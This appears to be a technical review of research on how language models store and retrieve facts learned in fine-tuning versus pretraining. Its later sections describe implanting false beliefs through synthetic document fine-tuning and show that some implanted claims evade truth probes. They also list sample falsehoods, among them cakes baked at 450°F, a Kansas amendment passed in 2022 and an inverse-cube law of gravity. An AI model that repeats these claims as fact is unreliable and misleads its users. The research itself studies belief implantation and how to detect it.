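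The toy MLP at the start of this report suggests how this could work. If every training sentence has the same ending, the keys that training creates at the last position may match only when both that ending and the country are present. Shifting the vector during training would make the keys depend less on the ending. First-stage training on five forms could have the same result in a different way. In the five-form copy, the vectors for the list prompt and the statement stayed similar through the later layers, while in the statement-only copy they became less similar. Jang and colleagues did not test which attention heads or MLPs are responsible, but the late MLPs that Nief and colleagues identified in other models might be.

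### Poor storage or no way in

The statement-only copy had stored nearly all the invented capitals, although it could recite them from one prompt and not from another. Changing one vector, with the weights left as they were, was enough to retrieve them through the failing prompt. So a failed prompt, or even several, can't by itself show that fine-tuning stored a fact in an unusual place.

The study does not show that fine-tuning stored the capitals where pretraining would have, because it did not compare them with pretrained facts or locate the weights that held them. The shift experiment also does not cleanly separate storage from retrieval, because a different state during learning left the model with different weights. A better ending would not fix every failure either. In the biomedical study, models had trouble combining two facts that they could recite separately, and the experiments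 on capitals did not test this.

Pretrained facts usually appear in more phrasings than fine-tuned ones, so a difference in how well a model retrieves them could come from the variety of phrasings rather than the stage of training. Separating the two explanations requires comparing facts learned at the same stage from different numbers of phrasings.

### Varied biographies and storage at the name

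Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran that comparison within pretraining. They trained small models, mostly with 124 million or 302 million weights, from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. In the plainest dataset, each person had one biography with a sentence for each of six attributes, much like those in Zucchet and colleagues' study except that the sentences were always in the same order. In the most useful varied dataset, each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

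The model trained on single biographies answered 9.7% of the questions correctly, and the one trained on varied biographies answered 96.6%. Even a larger model that had seen each single biography 1,350 times stayed near zero on the questions, though it could reproduce the text almost perfectly. Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. Accuracy was about 70% with five shuffled versions of the same sentences and 41% with five rewordings in the fixed order.

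To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's top-layer vectors at six points in each biography, one just before each attribute. After training on single biographies, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the point just before the employer appeared. After training on varied biographies, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly from the first point, when the model had read little more than the name. A second set of probes, trained on vectors from a model that had read only the name, showed the same pattern, and their accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on the questions.

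The fixed order explains the difference. When the employer always comes fifth, the model can predict it from the birth date, birthplace, university and major together, without linking it to the name. A question that contains only the name then leaves out most of what the model used to predict the employer. When the sentence order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model has to predict it from the name alone. The birth date, which directly followed the name in every biography, was the only attribute the model could often give when asked (33%).

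The probe results suggest that enrichment at the name depends on varied training text, although they don't identify the weights responsible. The model learned all of these facts in pretraining, but the probes still couldn't read the ones from unvaried text at the name. A fact from a repetitive fine-tuning set could be missing there because of the repetition rather than because it was learned in fine-tuning.

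Varying the biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with varied biographies to the pretraining data and left the biographies of the original people unvaried. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the fine-tuning questions covered only the celebrities. Probing again showed that more attributes were readable at the names. Adding ordinary books and Wikipedia text did not have this effect, so the added text had to resemble the biographies. A pretrained model fine-tuned on facts about a new person may benefit in the same way from the many varied biographies in its pretraining data.

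None of these studies isolates the effect of when a model learns a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text but taught all the facts during pretraining. Jang and colleagues varied the earlier training and taught all the tested facts late. Zucchet and colleagues came closest because they used equally varied phrasing for the early and late biographies. They concluded that the late facts mostly entered the same memories as the early ones.

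### Learning the fact first and the question later

Allen-Zhu and Li warn that fine-tuning is often too late to repair badly stored facts, but others have found later training more effective. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) reversed Jang and colleagues' order. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorise invented pairs, such as a book and its author, joined only by a meaningless token. They then taught it what the token stood for, using ordinary questions about some of the pairs.

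After 20 passes through 100 author pairs, one pass through 50 of them with a single question wording was enough for the model to correctly answer 98% of questions in wordings it had not seen. With eight passes through one pair instead, it reached 76%. This measure is generous because an answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. Eight models with up to 14 billion weights showed a similar improvement.

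The two findings are compatible, given what the model had memorised in each case. In Wu and colleagues' pairs, as in the statements about capitals, only the name could identify the answer, so the model had to link the name to the answer. Later training only had to connect a new question to that link. In a long biography with a fixed order, the model may never have formed the link, and questions about other people can't supply it.

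Wu and colleagues' models had also been trained on a lot of ordinary text before the experiment. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) gives such training as the probable reason its results were better than Allen-Zhu and Li's, since its Llama 2 models had already been trained on varied documents and question-answer pairs. Continued pretraining on new documents raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on questions about them from 9.5% to 27.2%, and the 70-billion-weight model's from 17.2% to 41.7%, but both models still answered most of the questions incorrectly.

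### When questions about some facts unlock others

In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) ask when fine-tuning on questions about some pretrained facts gives access to the rest. They analyse a model with one attention layer and one MLP. It learns sentences made up of a subject, a relation phrase such as "was born in" and an answer. A question contains the subject and a marker that signals a question, but no relation phrase.

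After a subject, the pretrained model predicts a relation phrase rather than the answer. The gradients in the proof indicate that each fine-tuning question trains the model to suppress the relation phrases it would otherwise predict when the question marker is present, so that the answer becomes the most likely prediction. But a question about one person mainly suppresses the phrases that occurred with that person in pretraining. For the marker to produce answers about everyone, the questions must together cover enough of the phrases in use. Xu and Chen call this relation covering.

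Let *R* be the number of phrases in use, *K* the number of phrases in which pretraining presented each frequent fact, and *n* the number of fine-tuning questions, all about frequent facts. If *n* is large enough relative to *R*, the error rate on facts that fine-tuning did not revisit is at most

*R* × exp(−*nK*² / (2*R*²)).

If *R* = 10, *n* = 100 and each fact appears in two phrasings, the exponent is −2 and the bound is 1.35, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. With five phrasings, the exponent is −12.5 and the bound is below 0.004%. With two phrasings and 500 questions, the bound is about 0.05%. When *nK* is small compared with *R*, the model may keep failing on a fixed share of the facts even though its weights encode them.

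The formula accounts for why varied biographies help and why including celebrities improved results for other people. But it relies on strong simplifications: every token's vector is at right angles to every other, word order has no effect, and part of the MLP is fixed in advance. Xu and Chen found the predicted trends in GPT-2 models trained from scratch on films and their directors. Their test on an ordinary pretrained model is weaker. Llama-3.2-1B correctly answered 26.4% of the test questions about capitals after fine-tuning on places with many Wikipedia views, and 20.9% after fine-tuning on places with few. Page views are only a rough stand-in for the number of phrasings in pretraining.

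*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) gives similar advice, based on how fine-tuning changes attention. When its one-layer model is fine-tuned on facts it learned only weakly in pretraining, attention shifts away from the subject and toward the wording of the question. This can suppress other facts that the model still stores.

### Evidence from larger models

The size of the effect varied even among Jang and colleagues' largest models, which had about 1.5 billion weights. With statement-only training, Pythia-1.4B completed 4.0% of the list prompts and Llama-3.2-1B 4.8%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 60.3%. Replacing the vector at the end of the statement prompt almost eliminated recall in Pythia-410M but only lowered it to 55.0% in Qwen. A model trained on many lists and labels in pretraining probably needs less help with them, so the complete failure after a colon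 may not occur in larger models.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found a broader gap between storing and retrieving facts when they tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions, two of which reversed the fact to ask for its subject. The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Letting them reason before answering reduced that to 11% or 12%. The encoded share may be somewhat too high because the article can contain clues to the answer, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess.

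Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read articles and 99.5% of those from popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from little-read articles, compared with 84.6% from popular ones. This fits the idea that access depends on how a fact appeared in training, though rare facts may also be stored more weakly. All the facts in the study came from pretraining, so it can't show whether facts learned in fine-tuning are harder to recall in models of this size.

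Calderon and colleagues found that rewording their questions had no significant effect in any of the 13 models. This does not necessarily contradict the results on capitals, because they compared one full question with another. They did not test whether a large model that had learned a fact only from statements could complete it as a list entry.

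## False facts implanted with synthetic documents: what probes detect

In the experiments on capitals and biographies, a model could use a fact in more situations if the training text for that fact was varied. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* uses much more varied text. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, then train another model to predict their text. Anthropic uses the technique as one step in aligning its Claude models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *Believe It or Not* whether a claim implanted this way comes to resemble pretrained knowledge, both in how the model uses it and in the model's internal vectors.

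### Forty thousand documents about one claim

One of the 24 false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, comes up with specific examples of each kind, and writes and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture with LoRA, usually implanting one claim per copy of the model.

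Every synthetic document starts with the same tag, which the model is given as input but not trained to predict. The tag serves as a cue for the topic, making the model less likely to mention cakes in other contexts. Models trained on paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on tasks that involved the claim only indirectly.

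The researchers compared document training with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (instructions the model reads before the user's question) and kept the most convincing one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that changes MLP weights and is designed to leave outputs for other facts unchanged.

Both document training and prompting led models to use the claims in tasks that did not mention them. For the cake claim, these tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Direct editing mostly failed these tests. Only document-trained models also kept asserting the claims when challenged. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution, but one implanted claim was that they passed it by 52% to 48%. The researchers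 told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. In the published examples, the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models answered that it had failed.

The poor results of direct editing with AlphaEdit may come from how the stories were converted into edits rather than from the layers it changed. AlphaEdit links one subject to one object, so the researchers had to break each story into short separate statements, and the vectors it worked with often mixed the subject with the rest of the sentence. Models trained on the synthetic documents often accepted the true account when a simulated web search returned it, but the original model was about as easily swayed by a search that returned the false one.

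### Reading truth from a vector

A *truth probe* is a probe that researchers train to separate true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 statements that put real entities into categories, correctly or incorrectly, such as classing an airline as a company or as a plant. They recorded the vector *h* at the last token of each statement in layer 35 of the 70-billion-weight model, then fitted a direction *w* and a constant *b* so that

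*p*(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

came out high for true statements and low for false ones.

None of these statements concerned an implanted claim. To test a claim, the researchers appended either the correct answer or the implanted one to multiple-choice questions about it. They counted the claim as represented like a truth only if the probe classified both the implanted answer as true and the correct answer as false. Suppose *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0. In the original model, the vector after the correct answer, "350°F", is (1, 0), so *s* = 2 and the probe gives an 88% probability that the answer is true. The vector after the implanted answer, "450°F", is (0, 1), so *s* = −1 and the probability is 27%. If training swaps the two vectors, both classifications flip and the implanted claim passes the test.

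Most claims implanted with documents passed the probe test, except those that most blatantly contradict basic knowledge. But most claims also passed when the model was only prompted with them, which doesn't change its weights. The probe therefore can't distinguish a claim stored in the weights from one the model has just read. It may detect little more than whether an answer matches the one the model would give at that moment. A successful reading at layer 35 also doesn't show that the claim is stored in that layer's weights.

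The readings also depended on the format. When the statements were chat replies instead of multiple-choice answers, the probe often misclassified them even in the original model.

The size of the weight change is also a poor guide to where a fact is stored. Rank-one LoRA updates implanted claims well when training ran for ten epochs instead of one, but Wang and Veitch had already shown that very small updates can work at randomly chosen places in a model.

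### Probes trained to find the implanted claims

A probe trained only on ordinary facts could miss something that distinguishes implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single model and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They then trained a probe at layer 15 on true and false statements from 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this for each one.

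This *adversarial probe* is trained on implanted falsehoods labelled as false, so it can use any direction that separates them from true claims. The true implanted claims in its training data keep it from relying only on signs that the model learned something recently or from synthetic text.

| Kind of claim | Example of a false claim | Result of the adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Detected as false |
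| Wrong on a technical point | Roman concrete absorbs methane to repair itself | Detected as false |
| Event before the model's training data ends | Kansas voters removed abortion rights in 2022 | Three of five escaped detection |
| Event after the model's training data ends | An uprising against Syria's Assad failed in December 2024 | All escaped detection |

Slocum and colleagues describe the claims that the probes did not detect as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. Their test supports only the narrower conclusion that no direction learned from the other topics distinguished these claims from genuine knowledge. It would miss a direction that worked only for the Kansas topic.

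Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The researchers analysed one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into features people can often interpret. Some of the features that contributed most responded to false statements, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to descriptions of things as normal and conventional. The synthetic documents use words such as "surprising" much more often than web text does, so the probe may partly have learned their style.

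A further test supports this. When the researchers trained the probe without the true implanted claims, it correctly classified more of the false claims about earlier events as false, though two of the five still passed as true fairly often. Document training evidently leaves marks unrelated to truth. These may have been unusually strong in this model because its training included no ordinary web text.

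### Agreement with what the model already knows

The claims that passed as true were mostly those that the original model rated as plausible. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to each false answer before training. On most of their tests, this probability explained close to 60% of the variation in how well training implanted the claims.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge also needed more documents and were more sensitive to warnings. The researchers added a notice to the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. This weakened the least plausible claims but had little effect on the others. Training failed when it used chats in which a system prompt told the model to *pretend* that the claim was true. Without that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers.

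Training only partly implanted the gravity claim. The model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but it called the law false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that contained the law. Training had not erased the inverse-square law, and the wording of the request determined which law the model used.

An implanted claim thus seems to look like a pretrained fact internally only if it agrees with the model's existing knowledge. A plausible reason is that many facts a model has learned depend on how gravity works, and training on documents about one claim can't revise them all. A false claim about an event after the end of the training data conflicts with very little, because the original model has no record of what really happened. It may therefore contain nothing that marks the claim as false. Much the same is true of the invented people and countries in the earlier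 experiments, so those experiments reveal little about how a model stores a new fact that contradicts an old one.

The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of the earlier work on document training, argues that language models have no crisp, easily checked beliefs, only a collection of belief-like tendencies. If so, the question of which law of gravity a model really believes has no single answer, and a probe that gives one measures only some of those tendencies.

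### A trace of the whole topic

Implanted claims also appear in models' answers more readily than pretrained facts do. One model trained by Slocum and colleagues had learned a false account of how regulators reviewed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model's answer mentioned Relyvrio.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a matching bias in the vectors. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each position, they took the vector from the middle layer of each model and averaged the difference:

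*d* = average of (*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)).

Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single text. If the difference is (2, 1) on one text and (2, −1) on another, the average is (2, 0), which keeps only the change common to both.

The researchers used Patchscopes to decode *d* into tokens. For a small Gemma model trained on the cake documents, the most probable tokens included "Culinary" and the Korean words for art and science. They also added a multiple of *d* to the vectors at every position as the model wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model wrote a text that began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

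The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false claims from synthetic documents, and the rest had learned other narrow material, such as bad medical advice or a word-guessing game. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the 20 most probable tokens were related to the training topic. The researchers then gave GPT-5 the decoded tokens and examples of the altered text, and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. Another model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant GPT-5 had found the broad topic, and higher grades required details.

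| What GPT-5 could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Decoded differences and five test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Fifty test prompts, no differences | 39% | 1% |

To find out what the trace does, Minder and colleagues removed it while the models were running. They replaced the part of each fine-tuned vector that lies along *d* with the corresponding part from the original model. For example, if *d* points along the first coordinate, the original vector is (1, 4), and the fine-tuned vector is (3, 5), then the result is (1, 5).

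This made predictions of the synthetic documents worse in all three small models the researchers tested. On ordinary text, it improved the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models, but the result for Gemma was unclear because replacing almost any part of its vectors did some harm. The researchers conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push toward baking improves predictions on all of them. In Palit and colleagues' biography experiments, fine-tuning similarly shifted the answers for old facts in a common direction.

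Mixing ordinary text into the training data supplies the missing penalty. Adding 4,000 web texts to the 40,000 synthetic documents substantially weakened the trace. With 40,000 web texts, GPT-5's average grade was no higher than 2 for any model. In a small Llama 3.2 model, 4,000 web texts were enough to reduce the trace to the level of the original model, but the false claims also took hold less well. That side effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models.

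This is good evidence that the trace and the stored fact are different things. The trace can mostly disappear while the model still gives the implanted answers. It is also nearly the same on any text, so it can't by itself supply the implanted baking tip that fits each question, such as 450°F for oven temperature or frozen butter for ingredients. When the added vector makes a model write a baking guide, it probably only sets the topic, and the model's weights supply the details.

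Minder and colleagues found little or no trace in models after broad chat training, so the trace seems to depend more on how narrow the data is than on its coming at the end of training. Most experiments on fine-tuned facts use narrow data, so a difference between old and new facts in these experiments could partly be a trace of this kind.

### A signal of training order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, tested the effect of timing more directly by using similar data and varying only when the model learned it. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a random string of letters so that the model couldn't use what it already knew, and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, for five epochs each.

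Afterwards, they asked the model what each string meant, a question it had not seen in training, and recorded its vectors. The average vectors for the six groups, projected onto a plane, lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. A probe trained to tell the first group from the sixth was over 90% accurate on people it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best in the upper half of the network, at the end of the name and at the last position. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones. The probe performed at chance when the model had learned all the groups mixed together from the start.

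The result held for LoRA training of Llama-3.1-8B, with about 85% accuracy, and for small Qwen models. With further fine-tuning, the model could also learn to use the signal to say which of two stages a name came from, answering correctly for about 80% of new names.

### Familiarity, confidence and fading

The probe might detect how familiar a name is rather than how recently the model saw it, since the model has had the most time to forget the first group. The experiments do not fully separate these explanations. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, so the signal does not record when the model *first* saw a name. But a group also moved toward that end if it received 15 epochs of training instead of five. The direction that separates seen names from unseen ones also puts the six groups in the right order. Krasheninnikov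 and colleagues acknowledge that both could reflect some notion of confidence.

The researchers tested several measures of confidence in a model trained in two stages. They discarded examples until the two groups matched on seven statistics of the model's output scores, such as the highest score and how evenly the probabilities were spread. Then they trained new probes on the remaining examples. Because probes get worse with less data, they compared these with probes trained on random samples of the same size. Matching lowered accuracy more than random sampling did at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching on six statistics of the vectors, including length, had a similarly limited effect.

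Matching on confidence measures based on 20 sampled continuations of each prompt reduced accuracy by a few percentage points in most positions. So confidence as the researchers measured it does not fully explain the signal, although matching can only remove differences they measured.

The signal fades but does not disappear when the groups are mixed in later training. After the sixth stage, the researchers trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups together, which did not reward keeping them apart. Accuracy for the first and sixth groups fell from over 90% to about 63%, mostly in the first few epochs. In a version with more varied text and names such as "prickly cyan mouse", it fell from about 80% to about 60%.

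The signal also depends more on names than on facts. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages but with different questions in each, so the probe had to detect when the model had learned a particular fact. It was right only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it could no longer detect this at all. A new fact about a familiar person may therefore carry almost no sign of when the model learned it.

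The probe compares vectors at the same layer and token position, so its results don't show that early and late facts are stored in different weights. The model could have stored all six groups in the same MLPs, with each stage of training slightly changing what earlier stages had stored. The model also learned all six groups in fine-tuning, so the experiment contains no pretrained facts to compare them with.

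Other work suggests that models also retain traces of the order of their pretraining data. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) for whether one model derives from another. The test correlates the order of the first model's training data with the probabilities that the second model gives to those texts, and it still works after the second model has been fine-tuned. If order is detectable within a single stage of training, a probe that separates recent facts from older ones may be detecting order rather than a boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning.
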